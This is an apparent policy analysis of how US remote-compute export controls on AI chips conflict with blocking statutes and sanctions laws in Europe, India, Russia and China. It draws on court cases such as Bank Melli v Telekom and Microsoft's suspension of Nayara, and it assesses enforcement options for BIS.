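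The statute was dormant for many years, according to the 2023 case note *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, and the EU updated the statute's annex to cover them. European companies that kept serving listed Iranian banks now risked American penalties, but EU law forbade them to stop in order to comply with the sanctions.

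The Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, bought telephone and internet service from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom ended all the contracts in 2018, first with immediate effect and then with ordinary notice. It gave no reasons and had not asked for an exemption. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Lieberknecht points out that the group was also pursuing a multibillion-dollar merger there between its American subsidiary and Sprint. The Hamburg contracts were worth very little by comparison.

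A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the notice period ended, but then found the ordinary termination valid. Bank Melli appealed, and the appeal court referred the case to the EU's highest court. That court's answers, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), amount to a test in three steps:

1. The ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. The threat in the general law is enough.
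2. A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it didn't. German law would normally have left the whole burden on the bank, which couldn't see Telekom's internal papers.
3. If the company fails to prove this, a national court may treat the termination as void, unless the result would be disproportionate. The court weighs the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses. It also counts a failure to ask for an exemption against the company.

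In October 2022, about four years after Telekom's first notice, the Hamburg appeal court ruled against the company and didn't allow a further appeal. It considered the result proportionate mainly because Telekom had never applied to the Commission. *Hintergrund, aktuelle Rechtsprechung und aktuelle rechtspolitische Entwicklungen im Bereich der Sanktionsabwehr* (Schmidt, 2026) criticizes the court for holding that a company's wish to comply is enough, whether or not American law applied to the contract.

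Other customers have since used the statute in German courts. In June 2025 a Frankfurt appeal court held that a bank owed compensation to a German man of Iranian descent, according to Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance*. The bank had closed his accounts in November 2020, soon after the US Treasury listed him, and the court inferred the bank's motive from the timing.

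The position is less clear for a company still waiting for an answer to its exemption request. Clearstream, a German securities depository, was waiting when it froze an investor's holdings because of US sanctions. A Frankfurt court mostly sided with Clearstream, but in March 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgment and sent the case back, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU Blocking Statute* reports. According to Schmidt, the federal court refused to treat a pending application as automatically pausing the ban, but it also accepted that the threat of foreign sanctions can sometimes justify interfering with a customer's property.

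German authorities can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking Article 5, but Schmidt finds they have never done so. A company with large American revenue might well prefer the fine to American penalties, so its main legal risk in Germany is a lawsuit from the customer.

The EU can also stop protecting a customer. On September 29, 2025, it restored its own sanctions on Iran and froze Bank Melli's assets again, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025).

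The blocking statute does not cover the US compute rule, because its annex lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not export controls on chips. The Commission could add the rule to the annex, as it updated the list in 2018. Even then, no provider would have to accept a new customer. Schmidt says the difficulty lies in existing relationships, so a provider could turn away a new customer far more safely than it could close an existing account. Refusing an existing customer's request for extra chips would probably carry a risk somewhere between the two.

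The second step of the test would be awkward for a cloud provider. A provider that caps a customer at 757 H100s, the largest number below the American threshold, makes its motive obvious. If it tells the customer that US rules require the cap, it gives the customer evidence of that motive. But it also needs a record of that reason to show BIS that it complied.

### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, including employees' Outlook email and Teams. The EU was in the position of the home state here, even though Microsoft is American. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it had also lost access to its own data and to products covered by fully paid licenses.

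Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports Nayara's argument that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Nayara also argued that Microsoft should have given notice. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. India had no blocking law that Nayara could cite.

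The judge issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Two days later, just before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services, and Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The judge left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred (Yadav, 2025, *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*).

The court therefore never decided whether EU law required the suspension. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and business done there, so an American company's Indian subsidiary isn't bound merely because it belongs to a global group. The answer might have depended on whether Microsoft's Irish company, or staff in Europe, helped supply the service. The timing suggests that the lawsuit caused the restoration, but this isn't certain.

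During the suspension, Nayara used Rediff, an Indian internet company, for basic email but couldn't recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*. After Microsoft restored its services, Nayara said that its data was intact, ThePrint reported. The company was still running its refinery below capacity because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

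India's government repeated in July 2025 that it doesn't recognize unilateral sanctions, and it has promoted domestic software. That September, the information technology minister announced he was moving to Zoho, an Indian maker of office software. The government was already moving its employees' email to a Zoho platform under a contract that predated the Nayara dispute, so Nayara's experience added an argument for an existing policy. Switching to domestic email helps much less when a company needs hundreds of advanced accelerators.

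Nayara's loss of access to its own files made the suspension much harder to defend, and a provider obeying the November rule can avoid that problem. The rule restricts computing capacity above a threshold, not access to stored data. A provider without a license could reduce a customer from 800 H100s to 757 and keep the customer's files accessible. If it had to cut off all the chips, it could still give the customer time to copy its work, unless another rule restricted that transfer. The customer would then have a weaker case for an emergency order.

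### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offenses. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

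Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the ICC, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. He also said Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

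Microsoft later asked a committee of the British Parliament to correct its evidence about these contacts. According to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, from the news aggregator Briefly, Microsoft says the ICC itself made the decisions about users' access.

In both versions, one sanctioned official lost his email while the rest of the court kept its service. The versions differ on who made the decision, which could matter legally. If the ICC removed Khan's access, Microsoft refused nobody, and a judge would have had no refusal to reverse. A cloud provider could try the same approach by asking a reseller or a university to remove a barred user. If the customer declined and the rule left no other choice, the provider would still have to close the whole account.

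About two weeks before the report on Khan's email, Microsoft publicly promised Europe that it would promptly contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations there, using every available legal route, including the courts. It offered to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and let European partners use them if it lost in court.

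Microsoft has promised to sue, but it hasn't promised to disobey an order. American judges have given national security great weight in disputes over foreign records, and would probably do the same here. Microsoft's promise also concerns the suspension of operations in Europe, so it probably doesn't cover cutting off a single sanctioned user or a customer who rents too many chips. The backup code might keep existing machines running, but it wouldn't supply new accelerators.

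The United States has since extended its sanctions on the ICC. It sanctioned several judges in 2025, and in August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). On October 9 it sanctioned the court itself, according to Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026). Some services are exempt, and there is a six-month wind-down period, which would end in April 2027, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026).

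Reboul and the coalition want the Commission to bring these sanctions under the blocking statute before that period ends. Members of the European Parliament have also pressed the EU to protect the court, according to Euronews' *US sanctions threaten ICC's survival, MEPs warn Brussels* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that on November 9 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission gave no date for a decision.

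If the EU acts, European law would bar an American provider's EU subsidiaries from complying with the sanctions, while American law would still prohibit the parent from serving the ICC. Without a license or an exemption, a multinational provider could hardly satisfy both. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

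### Western cloud providers leave Russia

Western technology companies withdrew from Russia in two stages. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales there and Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Neither measure cut off all existing customers.

Broader legal bans followed almost two years later. In December 2023 the EU prohibited companies from supplying Russian businesses with certain software for managing a company or for industrial design and manufacturing. Suppliers had until March 20, 2024 to wind down existing contracts, and Microsoft warned Russian corporate customers that they would lose access to many of its cloud products around that date. In June 2024 the US Treasury announced a similar ban, effective September 12, that also covered IT support and cloud services for such software. In both cases suppliers had about three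 months, close to the 90 days that BIS now allows for existing computing services.

Amazon said in 2022 that it had no data centers or offices in Russia, so Russia had little to seize from it. Google had more to lose. In 2020 it blocked the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under American and European sanctions. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account in 2021 and set a daily penalty that doubled every week.

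In 2022 Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary, which left it unable to pay its employees and suppliers. The subsidiary began bankruptcy proceedings, and most of its employees left the country. The Tsargrad case was only one of Google's disputes in Russia, which had also fined the company for leaving up videos the state wanted removed.

Tsargrad's claim eventually grew, on paper, larger than the world economy. Tsargrad and other Russian channels tried to collect from Google in other countries, but the High Court in London ordered them to stop in January 2025. Google lost its Russian subsidiary, but the Moscow court couldn't make the parent company restore the account.

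Employees are harder to protect than bank accounts. In March 2022, Russian prosecutors reportedly warned several Western companies that they might arrest managers and seize property. A provider that expects to refuse customers in a hostile host state would need to move vulnerable staff out of the country before notifying the first customer.

### Private lawsuits in China

Chinese companies have begun to use their right to sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The Nanjing Maritime Court (2026) describes a matter it concluded in 2024 as China's first civil tort case under the law.

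In June 2024, after the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese marine engineering company, a European customer withheld its final payment of $11.86 million and broke off talks. On September 18 the Chinese company asked a court to arrest a vessel the customer still had in China, and the court agreed. The Chinese company sued for 86 million yuan on October 11, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026).

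According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the court explained to the European company how Chinese law treats those who help carry out foreign sanctions, and both sides asked for mediation. To free the ship, the European company applied to the country that had imposed the sanctions for a license to pay. It also gave the court a guarantee of about 99 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *The First Anti-Foreign Sanctions Case by China Company Pursuant to Article 12*.

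The parties settled 39 days after the lawsuit began, as Wolters Kluwer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* notes. The Chinese company recovered more than 84 million yuan, according to China Justice Observer's *First Tort Suit Under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025). The guarantee was larger than this amount because it was security for the claim, not the settlement payment.

Seizing the ship gave the Chinese company something to bargain with before any judge had decided whether the European company broke the law. A cloud customer could similarly try to freeze a provider's bank balance, its machines or the fees that a licensed local operator owes it. The license application matters just as much, because permission from the United States would let a company pay a Chinese creditor without breaking American law, much as a BIS license would protect a cloud provider.

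The Shanghai judgment against a Singaporean carrier is closer to a cloud cutoff, because the carrier had refused a service. The goods were electronics bound from Shanghai to Panama, according to HSF Kramer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*. The court awarded the shipper, a Hong Kong company, the full value of the goods, 4.99 million yuan, plus interest. Squire Patton Boggs reports that nobody appealed. In June 2026 the Supreme People's Court presented the judgment as a model case.

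Ordinary contract terms may offer little protection. Morrison Foerster (2026) warns that choosing a foreign governing law doesn't stop the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law from applying, and notes that the Nanjing court took its case despite an arbitration clause. A provider at Site A could write its contract under Singaporean law and still have to defend a suit by its Shenzhen customer in a Chinese court. Decree 835 gives customers a further right to sue if the authorities find a foreign measure improper.

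The Nanjing and Shanghai customers both received money. Neither case shows a Chinese court making a foreign company resume a service outside China, and a court in Shenzhen could not directly switch on a cluster in Malaysia.

### What decided whether the cutoff held

The table compares the disputes by four facts that a regulator can usually check in advance. It leaves out the Shanghai carrier, whose assets in China are unclear.

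| Dispute | Company's assets in the objecting state | Speed of the court | Substitutes | Did the sanctioning state insist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom and Bank Melli | Large, since Germany is its home market | Early interim order, but about four years to the final ruling | Other phone companies, if willing | General threat, no specific order needed | Termination void |
| Microsoft and Nayara | Indian subsidiary and customers | Notice to Microsoft two days before restoration | Basic email, without old files | Sanctions in force, no known action against Microsoft | Service restored |
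| Microsoft and the ICC prosecutor | Large European business | No known lawsuit | Proton Mail | Yes, and it later widened the sanctions | Account disconnected |
| Technology companies in Russia | Small for Amazon, larger for Google | Moscow court ordered Google to restore an account | Russian services, with gaps | Yes, with fixed dates from 2023 | Bans led to broad cutoffs; Google did not restore the account |
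| European company in Nanjing | A ship | Settlement about two months after the ship's arrest | Not relevant to a debt | It had a licensing process for payments | Most of the claim paid |

Courts in the objecting state could seize a company's assets there, but that didn't always make the company give way. Google abandoned its Russian subsidiary because the rest of its business was elsewhere, while Telekom couldn't abandon Germany. An American cloud company with large sales in China falls between the two, and its choice would depend on how much of its revenue comes from China.

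A training run can end long before a court's final ruling, so the interim order matters most in practice. If a host-state judge can order reconnection within days and the provider's local staff can carry it out, the customer may finish its run before any court decides who was right. If only headquarters can reconnect the customer, the judge can threaten fines but can't restore the service directly.

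A customer that can move elsewhere has less reason to fight a cutoff. Khan changed email providers, but Nayara had years of files that Rediff couldn't retrieve. An AI computing customer can usually save the state of a training run and continue on similar chips, but it must first find several hundred of them. Another provider using American chips would face the same license requirement, which makes both a lawsuit and Chinese accelerators more attractive.

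The home state's persistence seems to explain much of the difference between the Russia and Nayara cases. Western governments set deadlines for Russia, and companies prepared to leave. In India, the EU sanctioned Nayara, but Microsoft restored the company's service within two weeks of the listing, and there is no public record of a penalty. Five disputes are too few to separate the effect of persistence from that of other factors, especially since Microsoft had much more to lose in India than in Russia.

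At Site A, the customer's best response to being refused the extra 200 H100s is to sue in China. If the provider has no business there, the customer may win a judgment it can't collect. If the provider has a Chinese sales subsidiary with money in the bank, the most likely result is a claim for damages and an urgent application to BIS, while the chips in Malaysia stay off.

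## Estimate how much enforcement is left

A provider that can't obey both states will compare the expected costs of breaking and obeying the home state's compute rule. The expected cost of breaking it is the chance of a home-state penalty multiplied by the loss that penalty would cause. The expected cost of obeying it is the chance of a host-state penalty multiplied by the resulting loss, plus the profit from the customer the provider has to refuse. On money alone, the provider should obey if breaking the rule costs more.

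The foreign penalty can come from the host state, the customer state or both. At Site A, Malaysia would probably not punish a refusal, so a provider that obeys would mainly face Chinese penalties and lost business.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a US provider must decide whether to obey a US rule by cutting off a large tenant abroad. If it keeps the tenant, it faces a 30 percent chance of US penalties that would cost it $2 billion, for an expected cost of $600 million. If it cuts the tenant off, it faces a 60 percent chance of losing $500 million in the host state, for an expected cost of $300 million. The provider does better by cutting the tenant off unless the contract is worth more than $300 million in profit.

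If the host state can inflict a loss of $1.5 billion, the expected cost of obeying rises to $900 million. The provider then does better by keeping the tenant, even though the American penalty is still larger. To reverse this, the United States would have to raise the chance of its penalty above 45 percent or the loss from it above $3 billion. Raising the chance is probably easier, because Congress sets the maximum fines while BIS decides which sites to investigate.

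A fine alone would rarely come near $2 billion. The maximum civil penalty for one unlicensed shipment of 758 H100s is about $45 million at the chip price assumed earlier. A loss in the billions would have to come from many violations or from losing access to new chips. A large American provider could lose far more that way than from losing one ordinary tenant. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, and 10,000 bring in about $175 million.

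The same calculation can favor disobeying for a local operator that already has its chips and rents most of them to Chinese companies. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data center project, who described operators that had contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. Such an operator could lose half its expected revenue by obeying. By disobeying, it mainly risks its next shipment of chips, which matters less if it can't fill the building without those clients.

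### What the averages miss

A company can count a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion as an expected loss of $50 million, but it cannot treat a 5 percent chance that the police will detain its Shanghai manager the same way. The manager may refuse to carry out the order, and colleagues may resign. Before a provider compares expected financial losses, it has to deal with this danger by moving the decision and the administrator passwords out of the country and giving exposed employees time to leave.

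Leaving China may be difficult. Decree 835 already allows limits on entry and exit, and CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes further exit and entry rules that took effect on September 15, 2026. One article applies to Chinese citizens who violate export-control regulations. An engineer who only closed an account would not obviously fall under it, but one who sent controlled technology to headquarters might. Managers in the United States also face personal risk, since a willful export violation can lead to prison.

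Timing also matters, because a host-state court can freeze a bank account within days, while a US investigation may take years. If the $2 billion American loss in the example came five years later, its present value at a 10 percent discount rate would be about $1.24 billion. The expected cost of breaking the rule would fall from $600 million to about $373 million. That is still more than the $300 million on the other side, but by a much smaller margin. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then may discount the loss further.

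The probabilities are harder to estimate than the losses. Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026) includes a law firm's count of 153 people and organizations that China placed on its countermeasures list between December 2022 and June 22, 2026, or about 44 a year. China put another 119 organizations on its export-control list between January 2025 and the same date. The firm counted public notices by hand, so it may have missed some, and the totals include listings that China later suspended or withdrew. These numbers imply a low average risk for American companies, but Beijing doesn't choose its targets at random, and a provider that publicly cut off Alibaba would run a much higher risk.

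A lawsuit is probably more likely than a listing, because a customer can sue without waiting for the government. Several Chinese courts accepted damages claims against foreign companies under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展*. The Blocking Rules set no amount for fines, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*, so the size of an official penalty is hard to predict and a company can't use a legal maximum in its calculation.

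In June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also gained a procedure for investigating foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese firms or break off normal dealings with them, if this harms or threatens China's supply chains. In *商务部《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》视角下的反制与出口管制*, Feng and Wang (2026), of the law firm King & Wood, include interrupted data flows among the relevant harms and give disabled office accounts as an example. Cutting off rented accelerators could plausibly qualify. The procedure has no fixed deadlines, and the resulting restrictions can extend to companies that the foreign firm controls or helps to run. A provider with a licensed local operator in China could therefore put its business there at risk by refusing one tenant in Malaysia.

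### How governments have reacted since November 16

China reacted more strongly to the November rule than to US chip measures earlier in the year. In June, MOFCOM urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" but made no threats (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). On November 17, it promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the warning came days before President Xi was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen, and that a trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January.

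No Chinese prohibition order against the rule appears to have become public by December 5. Beijing has acted faster after earlier US measures. On June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later, two Chinese ministries restricted 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). MOFCOM's order protecting the five oil refiners came eight days after the US sanctions on Hengli.

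Beijing has gone nearly three weeks without issuing an order. It may be keeping one in reserve for the trade negotiations, or waiting for a customer to be harmed by a cutoff. The first large cutoffs may not come until the grace period for existing services ends on February 17, 2027, so the risk of an order seems higher in January and February than it was in November. A reasonable guess is perhaps a one-in-three chance of an order by the middle of 2027, and a failed truce would raise it.

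Even if China retaliates, the provider may not be the target. When China listed six American entities in August 2026, it also tightened export controls on drones and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that China also suspended follow-up factory inspections that US certification agencies carried out for Chinese certifiers. Much of the losses from such a package fall on other industries. A cloud provider deciding whether to obey will consider only its own losses, so a Chinese threat that worries Washington may have less effect on the provider. The suspended inspections are a bad sign for any plan to send American auditors into Chinese data centers.

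The Southeast Asian governments have been much more cooperative, and Malaysia has gone further than its first instruction to comply. On November 24 the United States added seven companies linked to Megaspeed to the Entity List. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies using chips in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority said it would advise all data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

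This advice covers only seven companies, not Chinese customers in general, so a provider can't cite it as the reason for refusing a company from Shenzhen. It is also only advice, although the Malaysian trade ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law. The ministry also corrected the American list, which placed three of the companies in Malaysia. It said that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, does not exist as a company there and does not operate in or rent from a Malaysian data center. An operator that screens customers by copying a US list could miss a firm or refuse the wrong one.

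Singapore is talking to US authorities about the rule and consulting the affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). It has also agreed with the United States to keep communicating about the Megaspeed investigation and a related one into the server maker Supermicro, AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports. Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the country didn't want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Ang reports both responses and quotes Serene Nah, a Digital Realty executive, as saying "it's still an interim rule".

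These governments have their own reasons to cooperate. BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia in particular is planning a lot of construction that needs American chips. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion. Malaysia therefore has reason to satisfy Washington without driving away Chinese investment.

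The summary of the rule describes what may happen to the five countries if they tolerate evasion, but not what they would have to do to escape the new license requirement. This weakens BIS's threat as an incentive, because a government that cooperates fully might see no improvement for its own companies. Singapore seems to be trying to negotiate such an improvement. It has agreed with Washington to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to advanced American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

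### How much overseas computing American providers run

US-headquartered providers probably run about half of the AI computing outside the United States. This estimate rests mostly on the survey by Richardson and colleagues, in which the American share was 48 percent of investment value and somewhat higher for AI projects. Given the survey's age and gaps, the real share today could easily be 40 or 65 percent.

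The share has probably changed since then, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Local cloud companies and Chinese-backed projects have grown quickly in places such as Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The November rule works in the opposite direction by letting companies with US headquarters bring chips into the five countries without a license.

The more useful number for enforcement would be the share of Chinese customers' computing that American providers host, but no published survey gives it. That share may be well below half. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan. None of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and YTL is an American cloud provider.

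A second invented example shows how much it matters which providers restricted customers use. Suppose American providers run half of a country's AI computing and make 90 percent of the refusals the rule requires of them, while local operators make 50 percent of theirs. If restricted customers' computing were also split evenly between the two groups, together they would make 70 percent of the required refusals. If American providers hosted only a fifth of that computing, the figure would fall to 58 percent. If half of that fifth then moved to local operators, it would fall to 54 percent.

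The result depends far more on the local operators than on the American ones. Raising American compliance from 90 to 100 percent would add only two percentage points to the 58 percent case, while raising local compliance from 50 to 75 percent would add 20. In Malaysia, BIS would therefore gain more from the government's help with YTL and its competitors than from stricter supervision of Microsoft. That help is available for now, but no comparable help is available in China, where a licensed local operator runs even the American-branded services.

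### Whether customers will move out of reach

Supporters of provider-based enforcement can point out that a customer who leaves an American provider still needs chips. Local operators also mostly use American accelerators, and the November rule applies to these wherever they are. American companies may also manage a growing share of new capacity in Southeast Asia. The Business Times, where Tan writes, has reported that the curbs are tilting Malaysia's data centers toward "American giants".

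The policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the research institute IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and calculates that this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026. On those figures, China would own roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents and rent more than a third of its total. If the rule cut off half of the rented chips and nothing replaced them, the total would fall by about 19 percent. The effect could be smaller, because some of the rented chips may be in the United States, where section 744.24 doesn't appear to apply.

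Critics of the restrictions argue that customers will go to operators that the home state can't effectively supervise. The most obvious choice is a local operator whose chips are already installed. US law may apply to it, but BIS has little to threaten it with if it wants no more American hardware. BIS has even less leverage over Chinese-owned data centers that use Chinese accelerators. In either case, the customer gets the compute that the American provider refused it. The United States also loses information, because an American provider knows who its large customers are and roughly what they use, and nobody reports on them after they leave. The revenue goes to a competitor.

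Customers could also stay and divide their work into tenancies below the threshold. At 757 H100s per tenancy, 670,000 chips would make nearly 900 tenancies. Dividing one training run among that many would be impractical, but dividing inference would not. BIS could close part of this gap by counting tenants with the same ultimate parent together across providers, but it would need reports from every provider because no single one has all the information.

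Early evidence from Malaysia suggests that some planned capacity will be cancelled rather than sold to other customers. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The former project manager thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is one anonymous source with an obvious interest in the subject, and the rule was only days old. But if he is even partly right, many displaced customers will find no equivalent cluster nearby.

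Some of this disagreement comes from different aims. A customer who moves to slower chips or waits a year for capacity is a partial success if the United States mainly wants to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but a loss if it mainly wants to know who is training large models. Over the next year or two, equivalent chips will probably be scarce enough to keep many customers from moving elsewhere, so refusals should work fairly well against large training runs. The critics' argument gets stronger each year that Chinese accelerators improve or operators keep chips they have already received.

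Data that could settle the matter should start to appear after February 17. Useful data would show whether tenants who lost service signed with other operators, how many American chips those operators held, and whether Chinese accelerators began to arrive in Malaysian data centers. Without it, a fall in the number of Chinese customers at American providers could mean either that enforcement worked or that the customers moved elsewhere.

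### What a regulator can change

BIS can strengthen its enforcement by requiring buyers to meet the most difficult obligations before it approves a chip export. A buyer waiting for a shipment has a reason to disclose its owners and tenants, and BIS can refuse the export without cutting off a service that foreign customers already use. This approach delays every buyer, including the many with no restricted tenants, and BIS needs enough licensing officers to read the applications.

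Such checks fail when circumstances change after delivery. Ang reports that Indonesian officials, at the FBI's request, raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks with missing GPUs, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. Splitting a large order could reduce this risk. For an order of 10,000 chips, BIS might release 2,500 every three months, each time after someone had confirmed that the earlier ones were in place and identified their users. The operator would have to accept idle space and a longer wait, and BIS would lose its leverage once it released the last installment.

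The home state can also require providers to keep customer records on its own territory, where a subpoena can reach them. The requirement makes the service less attractive to customers who distrust American authorities, including European customers, and a host state can defeat it with a law that requires local storage. It can also fail if the provider stops keeping copies there, as SWIFT did with the copies in Virginia that the US Treasury had relied on. It would do nothing at a site such as 21Vianet's, where the American company doesn't hold the customer list.

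Limiting reports to the customer's company name, ultimate parent and peak number of chips would remove much of the difficulty in Europe. But BIS would lose information that helps it uncover front companies, such as the same director appearing at four supposedly unrelated tenants. It could keep some of that benefit by letting an independent auditor compare directors' names and report only the matches.

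The same approach probably fails in China, because the list of companies is the sensitive part. Beijing might accept a certificate that doesn't name them, but BIS could not tell whether it was true unless China let an auditor in.

A provider can easily add a clause to new contracts in which the customer agrees that the provider may investigate its ownership, disclose its name and chip count to BIS, and reduce its capacity if the provider can't get a license. In a host state with no law against complying with the rule, this consent removes most claims for breach of contract. Existing customers may demand something in return for signing, and those with the most to hide will go to other providers. In China, consent doesn't replace the state's approval or remove the customer's right to sue.

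Chinese lawyers now recommend very similar clauses to their own clients. Feng and Wang advise Chinese exporters to demand end-user certificates from foreign buyers, trace who ultimately controls those buyers, and reserve the right to cancel if China restricts them. A provider could cite this practice to show that ownership checks and termination rights are normal in international trade. A court in Singapore would probably accept this argument more readily than one in Shenzhen.

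A regulator can also require a provider to tell BIS within a few days if host law stops it from sending a customer's records. The notice would say that an obstacle exists without describing the customer. BIS would then know which site it can no longer monitor and could hold back the next shipment. The duty is easy to perform, but it penalizes honest providers unless BIS treats them better than those that stay silent. A host state can also forbid the notice. For example, China's National Intelligence Law would oblige managers to conceal intelligence work they knew about.

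A monthly statement avoids part of that problem. The provider confirms that no foreign law or order has prevented a complete report, and BIS treats a missing statement as a warning. The provider can then reveal an obstacle by not sending the statement, which is harder for the host state to punish than an active disclosure. This still fails if the authorities order the provider to keep signing. BIS would also have to act on every missing statement, or providers would soon learn that they can skip one without consequences.

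Agreements between states can solve more of the problem than any of these measures, because they can make the host state's own officials responsible for reports and inspections. But they are slow and usually require concessions. The audit inspection agreement with China followed years of failed attempts, and either side can still stop cooperating. Singapore is a much better candidate. An agreement could offer Singaporean companies easier access to chips, perhaps on terms closer to those American companies get, in exchange for customer checks that Singaporean officials verify.

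Some of this cooperation already exists without a treaty. Indonesia's raid gave US investigators information from a site they had no right to enter. Malaysia's trade ministry has been checking with customs officials whether anyone re-exported imported chips, and whether that was lawful. Such help can end with a change of government or a trade dispute, so BIS can't rely on it as it could on an agreement. Still, this help gives the United States more knowledge of sites in Southeast Asia than the rule itself provides.

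The six measures work best in different places. At Site A, pre-shipment duties, contract clauses and Malaysian inspections could support each other. At Site C, less detailed reports would probably achieve more than a dispute over complete logs. At Site B, BIS has little influence except through control over new chips, and that works only if the operator wants them.

### When a provider's reports stop being informative

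A provider under pressure from its host state, or from its own sales department, can keep filing reports on time after they have lost most of their value. BIS can look for several signs without seeing a customer's data:

- **Crowding below the threshold.** A few customers will rent between 700 and 757 H100s by chance. Dozens of them, at one operator or with similar founding dates, suggest that someone is dividing a larger customer.
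- **Missing chips.** The number delivered should roughly equal the number rented, idle, in repair and in use by the provider itself. A gap that nobody can explain may mean diversion or an unreported tenant.
- **More business through resellers.** If a growing share of capacity goes to middlemen, the provider's list of customers no longer shows who uses the machines.
- **No difficult cases.** A large provider that reports no refusals, no corrected ownership records and no suspicious applications for a year is probably not looking for them.
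- **Heavy use of the recommender exemption.** Online shops and social media companies do need accelerators, but a sudden wave of them after February 17 would deserve a closer look.
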